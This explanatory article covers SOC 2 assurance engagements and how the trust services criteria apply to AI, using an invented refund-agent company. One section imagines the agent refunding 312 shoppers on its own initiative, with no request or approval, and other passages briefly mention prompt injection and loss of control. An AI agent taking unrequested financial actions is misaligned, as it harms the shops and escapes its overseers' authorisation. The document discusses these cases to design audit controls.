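# Third-party audit and assurance standards for AI systems and AI governance

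## How an assurance engagement and a SOC 2 report work

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a subject, measures it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. The audit of a company's annual accounts is the most familiar kind, but accountants now do similar work on subjects such as sustainability and computer security. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

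Interest in auditing AI companies arises because outsiders cannot check everything an organisation knows about itself. AI developers rarely let anyone inspect their proprietary software for reliability, security or harmful bias, as Jamie Roessner observed in *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as evaluators of AI. Roessner expects AI audits to resemble, in some respects, the System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations that US accountants already perform. SOC 2 is the one software buyers know best. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, which are the policies, procedures and technical measures that protect its customers' information and the systems that process it.

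### The three parties

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes assurance standards for accountants worldwide. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information and requires every engagement to have at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject of the engagement, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users use the practitioner's report to make decisions. The responsible party may use the report too, but at least one other user must exist, because the work is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

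Someone must also measure the subject against the criteria, and someone must hire the practitioner. Any of these parties, or an outsider, can take on either role. In a SOC 2 examination, the service company's management is the responsible party and usually takes on both of these roles as well. Customers and prospective customers are the intended users. They may have demanded the report, but they normally have no contract with the accountant who signs it.

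Management chooses the practitioner, but the practitioner decides which procedures to perform, when and how many, and has to add more if the evidence differs from what the plan assumed. Management has more say over the type of engagement. Where no law or contract dictates the type, the hiring party and the needs of the intended users generally shape the choice, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents US audit firms.

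Besides the three parties, the IAASB requires a subject that different people could measure consistently, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report. The US attestation standards follow the same model. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes them in numbered sections with the prefix AT-C, and it based the main ones on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Section 105 applies to every engagement. The 200 series adds rules for the level of service, and the 300 series for particular subjects.

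*A Review of AT-C Sections 205 and 206*, by Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, describes the two kinds of examination that US attestation standards have offered since a 2020 revision. SOC 2 examinations are assertion-based and fall under section 205. Management first measures the subject matter against the criteria and asserts the result, and the accountant then examines it. Under section 206, the accountant does the measuring, so the company need not devote resources to a measurement of its own. In February 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a broad rewrite of sections 105, 205 and 210. If adopted, it would apply only to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029.

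### Attestation, certification, evaluation and internal audit

Attestation is assurance work that US accountants perform under the AICPA's standards, and it ends in a signed report. In certification, a certification body decides whether an organisation or product conforms to a standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and issues a certificate if it does. An accreditation body may in turn confirm that the certification body is competent and impartial. A SOC 2 engagement is an attestation, so it produces a report rather than a certificate. Vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified", and this mistake matters because the opinion in the report may be unfavourable.

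A technical evaluation tests what a system does. In a penetration test, for example, hired specialists try to break into a network. AI researchers use "evaluation" for tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The result may be excellent evidence, but the tester does not ordinarily reach an independent conclusion about whether a company met a full set of criteria. In internal audit, an organisation's own staff assess its governance, risk management and controls, and advise on improving them, for the organisation's benefit.

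For SOC 2, the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) includes a criterion that requires a company to check that its controls are present and functioning. Its examples of such checks are penetration tests, ISO certifications and internal audit assessments. Management may do or buy these as part of running its controls, and the SOC 2 practitioner then examines the controls and checks together. The practitioner may use internal audit's work, but only after assessing the internal auditors' objectivity, competence and method. A practitioner who brings in a technical expert remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

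Accountants also sell services that resemble assurance but are not. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant performs tests that the parties agreed on in advance and reports the findings without an opinion. In a consulting engagement, the accountant gives advice for the client's own use. The vocabulary around AI is still loose enough to blur these distinctions. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit-software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places. A reader of any AI "audit" therefore can't rely on the title and has to check who reached a conclusion, against which criteria, and under whose professional rules.

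### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners do not offer certainty. The IAASB defines its levels of assurance by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches a wrong conclusion when the information being examined contains a material misstatement (an error large enough to affect users' decisions). For this to happen, an error must occur, the company's own controls must fail to catch it, and the practitioner's procedures must miss it too. The practitioner can directly influence only the last of these, so a practitioner who sees a high chance of error generally needs more evidence. The IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgment and does not expect practitioners to quantify them.

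In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and words the conclusion positively, stating that the controls were effective in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention that suggested a material misstatement. They may rely mostly on questions to staff and comparisons of figures, examine fewer items, and test few controls or none. Limited assurance can range from just enough to be meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise the procedures and warn that the assurance is substantially lower.

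The IAASB explains that even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because practitioners test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

The IAASB mostly prevents practitioners from handling a difficult subject by offering limited assurance instead of reasonable assurance. A subject or set of criteria that is unfit for one level is unfit for the other, and a shortage of evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance midway. Limited assurance requires less work, but the subject must still be measurable.

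In US terminology, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. A SOC 2 engagement must be an examination, because the attestation standards prohibit reviews of internal control, and the AICPA concludes that practitioners may not perform a review using the trust services criteria. Every genuine SOC 2 opinion therefore gives reasonable assurance, even if the system it covers is narrow.

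### The trust services criteria

SOC 2 dates from 2011. Before then, accountants reported on outsourced data processing under an auditing standard called SAS 70. The standard was meant to help the auditors of the customers' financial statements, but technology companies had begun presenting SAS 70 reports as proof of good security. The AICPA split the two uses into SOC 1 reports for financial reporting and SOC 2 reports for security and related matters. The current criteria go back to a September 2016 draft, which the AICPA intended both for SOC 2 and for examinations of a company's whole cybersecurity programme (IAS Plus, 2017).

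The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Thirty-three common criteria, in nine groups numbered CC1 to CC9, apply whichever category the company chooses. Security uses only these, while each of the other categories adds more, bringing the total across all five to 61.

| Group | Subject | Criteria | One thing a company must do |
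|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | 5 | Have a board that oversees controls independently of management |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 | Tell staff what their control duties are |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 | Consider the potential for fraud |
| CC4 | Monitoring | 2 | Report deficiencies to people who can correct them |
| CC5 | Control activities | 3 | Turn policies into working procedures |
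| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 | Remove credentials when a user's authorisation ends |
| CC7 | System operations | 5 | Follow a defined programme for security incidents |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 | Authorise, test and approve changes |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | 2 | Manage risks from vendors and business partners |
| A | Availability | 3 | Test recovery plans |
| C | Confidentiality | 2 | Dispose of confidential information as promised |
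| PI | Processing integrity | 5 | Control the completeness and accuracy of inputs |
| P | Privacy | 18 | Give people notice of privacy practices |

The first five groups reproduce the 17 principles of the *Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, which was revised in 2013. Its publisher is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of five private-sector organisations that publishes guidance on internal control, risk management and fraud. Only one criterion in these groups, on general technology controls, is specific to computers. The AICPA wrote the 16 criteria in CC6 to CC9 to supplement principle 12, which covers putting policies into action through procedures. So more than half of the criteria in a basic security examination concern how people run the company, such as whether the board is independent, whether staff are competent and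 whether management looks for its own weaknesses.

Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from those commitments, from law and from industry guidelines. Criterion CC6.4, for example, requires a company to restrict physical access to data centres, backup media and similar assets, and the practitioner judges whether the restrictions are enough to meet the company's commitments and requirements. A company that has promised its customers guarded buildings therefore has more to prove than one that has promised less. Similarly, the AICPA states that the availability category sets no minimum acceptable level of performance, so a service that promises modest uptime can earn the same clean opinion as one that promises to be almost never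 down. Readers need to see the commitments alongside the opinion to know what the company achieved.

Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which illustrate what meeting it might involve. For the criterion on logical access, they include segmenting the network and encrypting stored data where the assessed risk makes that appropriate. A company may adapt or replace these points, and the practitioner need not assess whether the company has addressed each one. In practice, the points carry somewhat more weight than this suggests. In autumn 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but not the criteria, as Colby explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). Yet the accounting firm EY warned service companies in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that they might have to change their controls and disclosures to comply.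 Optional guidance that auditors regularly consult tends to become an expectation, even if no company can fail an examination for ignoring a single point.

### One examination from start to finish

Suppose a company that has never had a SOC 2 report sells law firms a hosted tool for reviewing contracts, and a large client wants a report before it signs. The company may first pay accountants for a readiness assessment, a consulting engagement in which they look for gaps and recommend fixes but give no opinion. The AICPA cautions that accountants who design or implement a client's information systems may compromise the independence they need to examine that client later.

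Management then describes its system. The AICPA defines a system as infrastructure, software, people, processes and data, and the description must make clear which of these the company uses to provide the service. In this example, it would include the contract tool but probably not the company's own payroll software. The AICPA publishes separate description criteria because the practitioner will give an opinion on whether the description presents the system fairly, as well as on the controls. The description must also address subcontractors, such as the cloud provider that hosts the tool.

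Next, management chooses the categories. Law firms care about secrecy, so it selects security and confidentiality, which together have 35 criteria. It must address every criterion in a chosen category, except any that are irrelevant to the service. The AICPA gives the example of a privacy criterion on collecting personal information, which does not apply to a company that collects none directly from the people concerned.

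Management designs its own controls for each criterion. Colby notes that the AICPA's text does not define them. For example, criterion CC6.2 requires the company to remove a user's credentials once access is no longer authorised, but sets no deadline. Our contract-tool company might adopt the following control, which it would then have to follow: the personnel department notifies the IT team on an employee's last day, and the IT team closes every account within one business day.

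Management also signs an assertion, which the attestation standards define as a declaration about whether the subject accords with the criteria. For SOC 2, management asserts that the description is fair and the controls are effective. The practitioner must request a written assertion, according to *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*, a chapter in a Wiley handbook for accountants. Signing the assertion makes management responsible for the controls, so if they fail, the company cannot blame the accountant for not preventing the failure.

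The practitioner first tests whether the control's design would satisfy the criterion if everybody followed it. For example, the personnel department might have records of employees but learn about departing contractors only at the end of each month. Some former contractors would then still have working passwords even if everybody followed the one-day rule. A Type 1 report stops at this stage and gives an opinion on the description and on the suitability of the design as of a particular date.

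A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, such as January to December. The practitioner obtains a list of everyone who left during the year, checks it against payroll records to make sure nobody is missing, and selects 25 people. For each one, the practitioner compares the last working day with when the system log shows their accounts closing. The IAASB ranks inquiry below evidence the practitioner obtains directly, and spoken statements below documents made at the time, so the log is stronger evidence than the IT manager's assurance that the team removes access promptly. Evidence from outside the company is generally stronger still.

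If 23 accounts closed on time and two stayed open for more than a week, those two cases are exceptions. A Type 2 report has a section that describes the practitioner's tests of controls and their results in detail, so the law firm can read about both exceptions. A Type 1 report has no such section. This is the main reason for a buyer to prefer Type 2, even where both reports carry a favourable opinion. The buyer can see what the practitioner tested and decide whether the exceptions matter for its own use of the service.

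An exception changes the opinion only if the practitioner judges the failures to be material, individually or together. Two lapses may not prevent the company from meeting its commitments if it also reviews all access rights every month and the accounts closed late belonged to people who could not reach client contracts. The lapses would look much more serious if one of the accounts belonged to an administrator who logged in after leaving.

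Four outcomes are possible. An unqualified opinion, which the IAASB calls an unmodified conclusion, means that, in all material respects, the description is fair and the controls were suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, effective. A qualified opinion contains the words "except for", as in a finding that the controls met the criteria except for the removal of access. An adverse opinion means that the failures are too serious and widespread for an exception to give a fair picture. The practitioner disclaims an opinion when the missing evidence is of comparable importance, for example if the company had deleted most of its access logs. A smaller gap leads to a qualified opinion, and in some cases the practitioner withdraws from the engagement. Financial audits use the same terms, and the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a standard from the regulator of US public-company auditors, defines qualified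 and adverse opinions in nearly the same way.

Suppose management admits in its assertion that access removal failed all year. The IAASB requires a qualified or adverse conclusion about the subject itself, because an accountant who gave an opinion only on the assertion could call it fairly stated, since it is true. If the terms of the engagement specifically call for a conclusion on management's statement, the practitioner may approve the statement but must add a paragraph pointing to the failure it admits, so the reader still learns that the control failed.

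A SOC 2 report contains the opinion, management's assertion, the description of the system and, for Type 2, the tests and results. Its use is restricted to readers who know enough about the service to interpret it, typically customers and serious prospects under a confidentiality agreement. In the attestation standards, an intended user to whom a report is limited is called a "specified party". A company that wants a report it can show the public can commission a SOC 3, which contains an opinion on whether the controls were effective but omits the detailed tests, and so leaves out most of what a careful buyer would want to read.

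The IAASB notes that a practitioner's conclusion about a process also applies only to the period covered, not to whether the process will keep working. The practitioner considers events up to the date of the report and has no duty to perform further procedures afterwards. If the contract-tool company replaces its login system in February, a report on the previous year does not cover the replacement. Customers who want continuing coverage have to ask for a new report each year.

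### Why buyers ask AI vendors for it

Much of the demand for SOC 2 reports comes from companies that are themselves being examined. Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage risks from its vendors, and the AICPA's points of focus suggest doing so periodically and including the vendors' own vendors. A law firm's software supplier that has a SOC 2 report therefore has a reason to collect reports from its own vendors. Without these reports, each vendor would have to deal with inspectors or questionnaires from hundreds of customers.

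Purchasing departments were already asking software suppliers for SOC 2 reports when AI vendors entered the market, and they ask AI vendors for the same thing. These vendors receive contracts, medical notes, source code and other material that their customers have promised to protect. Supkis Cheek told the Journal of Accountancy that people who present AI assessment results to customers mostly "take a page out of the SOC playbook" and produce something like a summary SOC 3.

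In the same article, Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, imagines a large company that buys an AI system to screen résumés and wants to be sure it does not systematically favour or disfavour protected groups. A security-only SOC 2 report would give the company an opinion on the vendor's governance, access controls and handling of changes. The security criteria do not cover whether the system ranks candidates fairly, so a vendor with a biased product could still receive a favourable opinion.

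## What the trust services criteria would ask of an AI system

The trust services criteria do not mention artificial intelligence, but the AICPA worded them broadly enough to cover much of what a company does to control an AI system. An auditor applies the same 33 common criteria to a company that uses AI as to any other, and has to work out which AI practices are relevant to each.

Audit firms have published their own guidance on applying the criteria to AI. Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) places access to AI systems under CC6, monitoring for unintended use under CC4, software development under CC8.1 and AI suppliers under CC9.2. Baker Tilly suggests that a company train only on approved datasets, test models for accuracy and bias before release, record every retraining and watch for drift, a decline in a model's performance over time. Neither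 list has official standing. Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance at EY, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to outside frameworks but have to supplement them, and EY has written its own framework for audit clients that use AI. Two auditors may therefore ask the same company for different evidence.

The firms also disagree about what the criteria cover. Schellman says the SOC 2 categories do not necessarily cover subjects such as fairness, bias and safety, while Baker Tilly presents tests for bias as support for the processing integrity criteria. Both can be right, because the auditor judges controls against the company's own commitments to its customers. If a vendor promises to rank job applicants fairly, its examination probably covers bias, which it would not if the vendor promised only to rank them quickly.

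### A company with a refund agent

Tolliver, an invented company, uses an AI agent to handle refund requests for 300 online shops. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it through other software. Tolliver's agent reads a shopper's message, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the request to an employee. Tolliver rents the language model from a larger AI company and steers it with a prompt, a page of standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

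In its contracts with the shops, Tolliver promises to answer every request within 24 hours, pay no refund above $200 without an employee's approval, keep order data confidential, and keep a log of every decision for a year. It makes no promise about how often the agent will decide correctly.

### Board oversight and risk assessment

CC1.2 requires a board that is independent of management and oversees how internal control develops and performs. Tolliver's board could give one of its committees written responsibility for AI risk. The committee would see figures on wrong refunds and security incidents every quarter and could block the launch of a new version. Tolliver could also name one executive as the agent's owner, which would help it meet CC1.5, the criterion on holding individuals accountable for their part in internal control. Under that criterion, the AICPA suggests that boards consider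 rewards and excessive pressures, so an auditor might reasonably ask whether the owner's bonus grows with the share of requests the agent closes without human help.

The auditor would read the committee's charter, the papers its members received before each meeting, the minutes, and any assessment of whether the members know enough about AI to question management. Minutes that record a question at one meeting and an answer at a later one are stronger evidence than a line noting that the committee "discussed AI".

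None of this limits how much risk the board may approve. The committee could learn how often the agent errs and decide that the savings justify the errors, and Tolliver would still comply with CC1. The independence requirement also weakens as companies get smaller. The AICPA counts the owner of a small business as its board, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that smaller, less complex organisations may meet the oversight objectives with a simpler structure. That seems sensible for a ten-person payroll company, but less so for a ten-person AI company whose agent spends other people's money.

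CC3 covers risk assessment. A company must identify and analyse the risks to its objectives, consider fraud, and assess changes that could disrupt its controls. The AICPA's examples of such changes include new technologies and rapid growth. Tolliver's risk register would include misuse, such as a shopper hiding instructions to the model inside a complaint (prompt injection) or fraudsters finding wording that reliably produces a refund. It would also include loss of control, in which the agent acts outside what Tolliver intended and nobody can promptly stop it. Staff would estimate the likelihood and damage of each risk and choose a response.

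The auditor would check the register's revision history against Tolliver's incident records to see whether any incidents are missing. Results from specialists who tried to trick the agent would also be useful. But the auditor could establish only that Tolliver estimated the likelihood of losing control of its agent. Judging whether the estimate is right would be much harder, since nobody has a long record of such failures. Management may also accept a risk, one of the four responses the AICPA lists, along with avoiding, reducing and sharing it.

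The criteria leave a larger gap for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. CC3 covers risks to the company's own objectives, but the worst misuse of a powerful model would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. The AICPA counts public statements among a company's commitments, so a developer's published safety policy might bring some of these dangers into the examination. But it describes commitments as declarations to customers about how a system performs, and the SOC 2 opinion covers only the five categories. An auditor could fairly conclude that a promise to refuse help with biological weapons belongs to none of them.

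### Access to model weights and the agent's permissions

A developer would apply criteria in CC6 to its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the weights are among the developer's most valuable assets. The relevant criteria require a company to protect information assets from security events, restrict access by role, and restrict the movement and removal of information. A developer could keep an inventory of every copy of the weights, encrypt each one, give access to a short list of named staff, and require two people to approve any export. The auditor would compare the access list with current job roles, trace logged exports to their approvals, and inspect the settings that enforce the two-person rule.

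The criteria do not specify which attackers these measures must withstand. The developer decides that when it assesses its risks and makes its commitments. Controls that would stop a careless employee may be useless against a foreign intelligence service, so two developers with very different levels of protection could both receive clean opinions.

Tolliver has no weights to guard, so its main question under CC6 is what the agent may do. The AICPA already expects companies to identify and authenticate software as well as people, and CC6.3 calls for least privilege, which means giving each user only the access its work requires. Tolliver could give the agent its own account, let it read only the order under discussion, and allow payments only to the card the shopper paid with. The $200 limit should be in the payment software, because a cleverly worded complaint may get the model to exceed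 a limit that is written only in the prompt.

An auditor can test such a limit directly by attempting a $201 refund in a copy of the system and checking that the payment software rejects it. The auditor would also inspect the account's permissions and ask who can change them. CC6 does not cover whether the agent makes correct decisions within those permissions, so a system can meet it even if the agent pays $199 to someone who is owed nothing.

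### Monitoring, incidents and changes

CC7.2 requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies that point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors that affect its ability to meet its objectives. For Tolliver, misuse detection could mean an alert whenever refunds rise sharply for one shopper, one shop or one kind of complaint. If fraudsters discover that "the courier admitted fault" gets them paid and share the phrase online, the alert should reach an employee who can pause the agent. The auditor would inspect the alert rules and measure how long staff took to respond to a sample of alerts. A record of a practice shutdown would show that the pause button works.

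Alerts of this kind detect departures from normal behaviour, so they miss the errors of an agent that has been wrong at the same rate since its first day.

Incident reporting has a similar limit. CC7.4 requires a company to respond to security incidents under a defined programme and to communicate them "as appropriate". The AICPA defines a security incident as an event that caused, or could have caused, the company to miss its objectives. If a criminal used a developer's model to attack a hospital, the developer's own systems might have worked as promised, and the developer could then argue that no security incident took place. Only P6.6 explicitly requires a company to notify regulators. It belongs to the optional privacy category, and the AICPA explains it in terms of personal information.

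CC8, the criterion on authorising, testing and approving changes, covers data as well as infrastructure, software and procedures, so retraining a model on new examples counts as a change even if nobody edits any code. Baker Tilly recommends that companies put retraining and architecture changes through formal change management and decide who has the authority to make them. Prompts need the same treatment, because an employee could alter thousands of refunds by adding "give regular customers the benefit of the doubt" to Tolliver's prompt.

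Before each release, Tolliver could run the new prompt or model on 500 old requests with known correct answers, and have a second employee approve the results. The auditor would obtain the full history of prompt and model versions, pick several, and check that the test and approval came before the release. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, Wolf & Company, another audit firm, treats it as critical that nobody can approve or test their own work. AI complicates this rule because, if one coding agent writes the change and a second copy of the same model approves it, the log contains two accounts but the reviewer probably shares the writer's blind spots.

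CC8.1 requires testing but doesn't set a pass mark. Management could release a version that gets 440 of the 500 old requests right if 440 meets the pass mark it chose. Some changes will also happen outside Tolliver's process. A shop may rewrite its refund policy, and the agent will start applying the new text, including any ambiguities, without a new release.

### Model suppliers

Tolliver rents the model that makes its system's decisions. The AICPA's points of focus for CC9.2, the criterion on vendor risk, cover service levels, performance reviews, and procedures for ending the relationship. Tolliver could negotiate advance notice of model changes, the right to stay on a fixed version for some months, and a ban on training on its shoppers' messages. It could also run its 500 test requests on every new version the supplier offers and keep a second supplier ready.

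The auditor would read the contract, check that somebody at Tolliver had studied the supplier's own SOC 2 report, and ask what Tolliver did about any exceptions in it. The answer often shows whether a company manages its vendors or only files their reports. A small customer may have little power to get the contract terms it wants, and CC9.2 does not change that. The supplier's report is also likely to cover the security of the service but not the quality of the model's judgment. Tolliver could therefore receive a clean report from its supplier and give the shops a clean report of its own without any outside opinion on whether the model understands refund policies.

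### Training data and the privacy criteria

The optional privacy criteria cover personal information from collection to disposal. Those on purpose, consent, deletion and accuracy are the most relevant to training data. P4.1, for example, limits the use of personal information to the purposes the company has identified. If Tolliver told shoppers it would use their messages to handle refunds and later wants to train a model on those messages, the AICPA suggests in its points of focus that the company first document the new purpose, notify the shoppers and get their consent.

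A suitable control would be a register that shows where each dataset came from, what permission covers it and which models used it. The auditor could trace each of 25 messages from a training set to a notice or a consent, then check that the set contains no messages from 25 shoppers who refused.

Deletion is harder. P4.3 requires a company to dispose of personal information securely, and Tolliver can prove that it erased a shopper's messages from its files. But a model trained on those messages may still be able to reproduce parts of them, and the criteria include no test for whether the model "retains" the information.

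It is also unclear how P3.1, the collection criterion, applies to developers that train on text gathered from the web. They might claim its exemption for companies that collect nothing directly from the people concerned. But under the same criterion, the AICPA suggests confirming that third-party sources gathered their information fairly and lawfully, which is a reason to think the exemption does not apply. The privacy category does not cover copyrighted material unless it is also personal information.

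The groups that remain raise fewer new difficulties. The table applies them to Tolliver.

| Group | Existing requirement | AI control that could meet it | Evidence | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC2 Communication | Tell outside parties about matters that affect internal control | Tell shops what the agent may decide alone and which mistakes it tends to make | Dated notices to shops | Shoppers may never learn that an AI refused them |
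| CC4 Monitoring of controls | Check that controls are present and working | Employees re-decide a sample of requests each month | Worksheets and dates of fixes | Management decides what error rate counts as a deficiency |
| CC5 Control activities | Reduce risks to acceptable levels | An employee approves refunds above $200 | Approval log, with time spent on each case | Whether employees think before they click |
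| Availability | Test recovery plans | Switch to a second model or to staff during an outage | Results of a dated drill | Quality of decisions under the backup |
| Confidentiality | Dispose of confidential information as promised | Delete old prompts and order data, including the supplier's copies | Deletion logs and the supplier's confirmation | Anything a model has already learned |

### How bad refunds can pass a good audit

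Suppose Tolliver adopts all the controls above and commissions a Type 2 report on security alone. During the year the agent decides 480,000 requests and gets 6% of them wrong. It tends to approve claims that a parcel never arrived, even when the courier has a signature, and it pays 18,000 people who should have received nothing. At an average of $45 each, this costs the shops $810,000. It also refuses 10,800 people with valid claims, many of whom wrote in poor English.

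The auditor selects 25 refunds above $200 and finds an employee's approval for each. The auditor also finds that every prompt change in the sample was tested and approved, that former employees lost their access on time, and that the agent's account could do only what its permissions allowed. Staff answered the alerts, and the board committee met four times and asked good questions. All 28,800 wrong decisions came from an authorised account that stayed within its limits. Tolliver receives an unqualified opinion, and deserves it, because its controls met the criteria given the promises it made.

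The processing integrity category would not necessarily prevent this, because its five criteria are narrower than the AICPA's description of it. The AICPA describes the category as addressing whether systems achieve the purpose for which they exist and work free from error, delay and omission, which a refund agent that is wrong 6% of the time should struggle to satisfy. The criteria themselves require policies and procedures over inputs, processing, outputs and storage, and the output criterion requires accurate delivery "in accordance with specifications", which Tolliver writes.

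If Tolliver specifies only that the agent will return a decision and a reason for every request, the wrong refunds still meet the specification. If it specifies that at least 97% of decisions will match the shop's written policy, it needs a control that measures the match, perhaps two employees who independently re-decide 400 requests a month. The auditor can then repeat some of their work, and Tolliver has to correct or disclose a 6% error rate as a failure. Supkis Cheek of Caseware described this choice to the Journal of Accountancy as "scope negotiation," in which the vendor first considers its AI risks and what it wants to mitigate, and this helps determine the criteria. A shop that cares about accuracy should get an accuracy figure into the contract before the audit period begins.

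It should also ask for processing integrity by name. Schellman says the category is one of the rarest in SOC 2 examinations because most companies have thought it relevant only to transaction processors, such as payroll providers and claims processors. The firm considers it very relevant to AI systems.

### When nobody asked the agent to act

Auditors often test a payment by tracing it back to the person who approved it. This usually works with ordinary software, because either an employee clicked a button or a fixed rule took effect, and the auditor can read the rule and find out who approved it. When an AI agent initiates a payment, the auditor may not be able to trace it back to a person's approval.

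Suppose Tolliver lets its agent look for problems without waiting for complaints. One night the agent reads a courier's delivery data, concludes that a depot has lost a van-load of parcels, and refunds 312 shoppers $60 each. The parcels arrive the next morning, and the shops have lost $18,720. No shopper asked for a refund and no employee approved one, but each payment was under the $200 limit and came from a valid account.

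The existing CC6 criteria cover the identities of software as well as people, so the log should at least show which agent paid. It is harder to say who authorised the payments. The nearest thing to an approval is Tolliver's decision, months earlier, to connect the agent to the payment system. An engineer made the connection, a product manager wanted it, an executive owns the agent and another company trained the model. CC1.5 requires Tolliver to hold individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether to refund those 312 people.

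Tolliver could narrow the gap with a written mandate for the agent. It would list the events that allow the agent to act unprompted, the actions it may take, its daily spending limit, the employee responsible for it and the date the permission expires. The daily limit matters because limits on single payments don't restrict the number of payments. A cap of $5,000 would have stopped the overnight run after 83 refunds. The log would record what triggered each action, which version of the prompt and model was running, what data the agent read and which part of the mandate covered the action. An auditor could then take 25 unrequested refunds and trace each one to a permission that a named person had granted. The agent's own written explanation would be weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done.

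This gives the auditor somebody to hold responsible, though that person did not make the decision and may not have been able to foresee it. An owner with the time and authority to restrict the agent is meaningfully accountable, but one who signs for ten thousand actions a night mainly takes the blame. The criteria's language about authority, competence and reporting lines contains the elements of a better test, but the AICPA wrote it for organisations in which people make the decisions.

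### Assurance on controls and assurance on outputs

In a SOC 2 examination, auditors can give assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its outputs. Even when the examination covers processing integrity, they assess outputs only through the procedures that govern them. Other forms of assurance may not have this limit.

Some AI outputs meet the IAASB's requirement that different people could measure the subject consistently, so the claim is too broad as a statement about assurance in general. Two trained clerks who read the same refund policy and courier record will usually agree on whether a shopper should get the money, so an accountant could examine a statement such as "at least 97% of our refund decisions last year followed the shop's written policy". The same approach would fail for an AI companion's advice to a grieving user, because sensible people would score the advice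 differently.

Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements on how a system functions are probably more likely at the companies that develop AI, while those at the companies that use it may focus more on governance. If so, the supplier's auditor might examine how the model performs on general tasks, and Tolliver's auditor might examine Tolliver's governance, without either of them checking a refund against a policy.

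The required accuracy also depends on the use. Jackson compared AI that helps book a vacation with AI that performs heart surgery, which call for very different tolerances. An auditor needs a stated tolerance to test against, and at present the company under examination normally states it. Even with a stated tolerance, a sample of ordinary requests may miss rare failures and cannot show how the agent will behave next year.

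Controls and outputs are also harder to separate than the claim implies. Tolliver tests each new prompt to prevent wrong refunds. If nobody measures wrong refunds, nobody knows whether the testing works, and an auditor can confirm only that employees followed the procedure. It seems more useful to separate outputs that people can score consistently from those they can't, and to expect auditors to examine the first kind.

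### The proposed 2027 criteria

In October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft, a proposal open to public comment, that would replace the 2017 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes a general reorganisation. The AICPA would combine criteria that overlap, drop some that companies no longer need and add requirements in areas that deserve more attention. It would also add points of focus on seven AI subjects:

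- AI governance
- model monitoring
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. A company that waits and has an audit covering calendar year 2028 would probably give its customers its first report under the new criteria in early 2029.

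Two related changes affect how auditors will use the draft. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast announcement, expects criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. Accountants currently also use the trust services criteria to examine supply chains and whole cybersecurity programmes, which is one reason the wording is so general. In November the AICPA asked for comments on a separate revision of the criteria for describing a system, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026).

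The AI subjects would be points of focus, which are currently optional. Baker Tilly explains that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. If the AICPA keeps these rules, Tolliver could read the point on prompt manipulation, decide that the payment limit and the fixed destination card already make such manipulation unprofitable, and add no further control, and the auditor might well agree.

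Ignoring the subject would be riskier. An auditor who found that Tolliver had never considered manipulation of its agent could decide that its risk assessment was inadequate. Tolliver would then have failed the criterion on risk assessment, and the point of focus would have served as a reminder to ask. The AI points would probably have most of their effect in this way. They would also give audit firms a common starting list, which should make their requests for evidence less improvised.

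The response to the 2022 revision, which changed only points of focus, suggests that many companies would treat new points of focus as nearly compulsory. Wolf & Company said the changes introduced "new control requirements". AAFCPAs (2023), an accounting firm, acknowledged that points of focus are not criteria but still advised companies to incorporate them. A vendor that expects its auditor to ask about data poisoning will generally prepare an answer.

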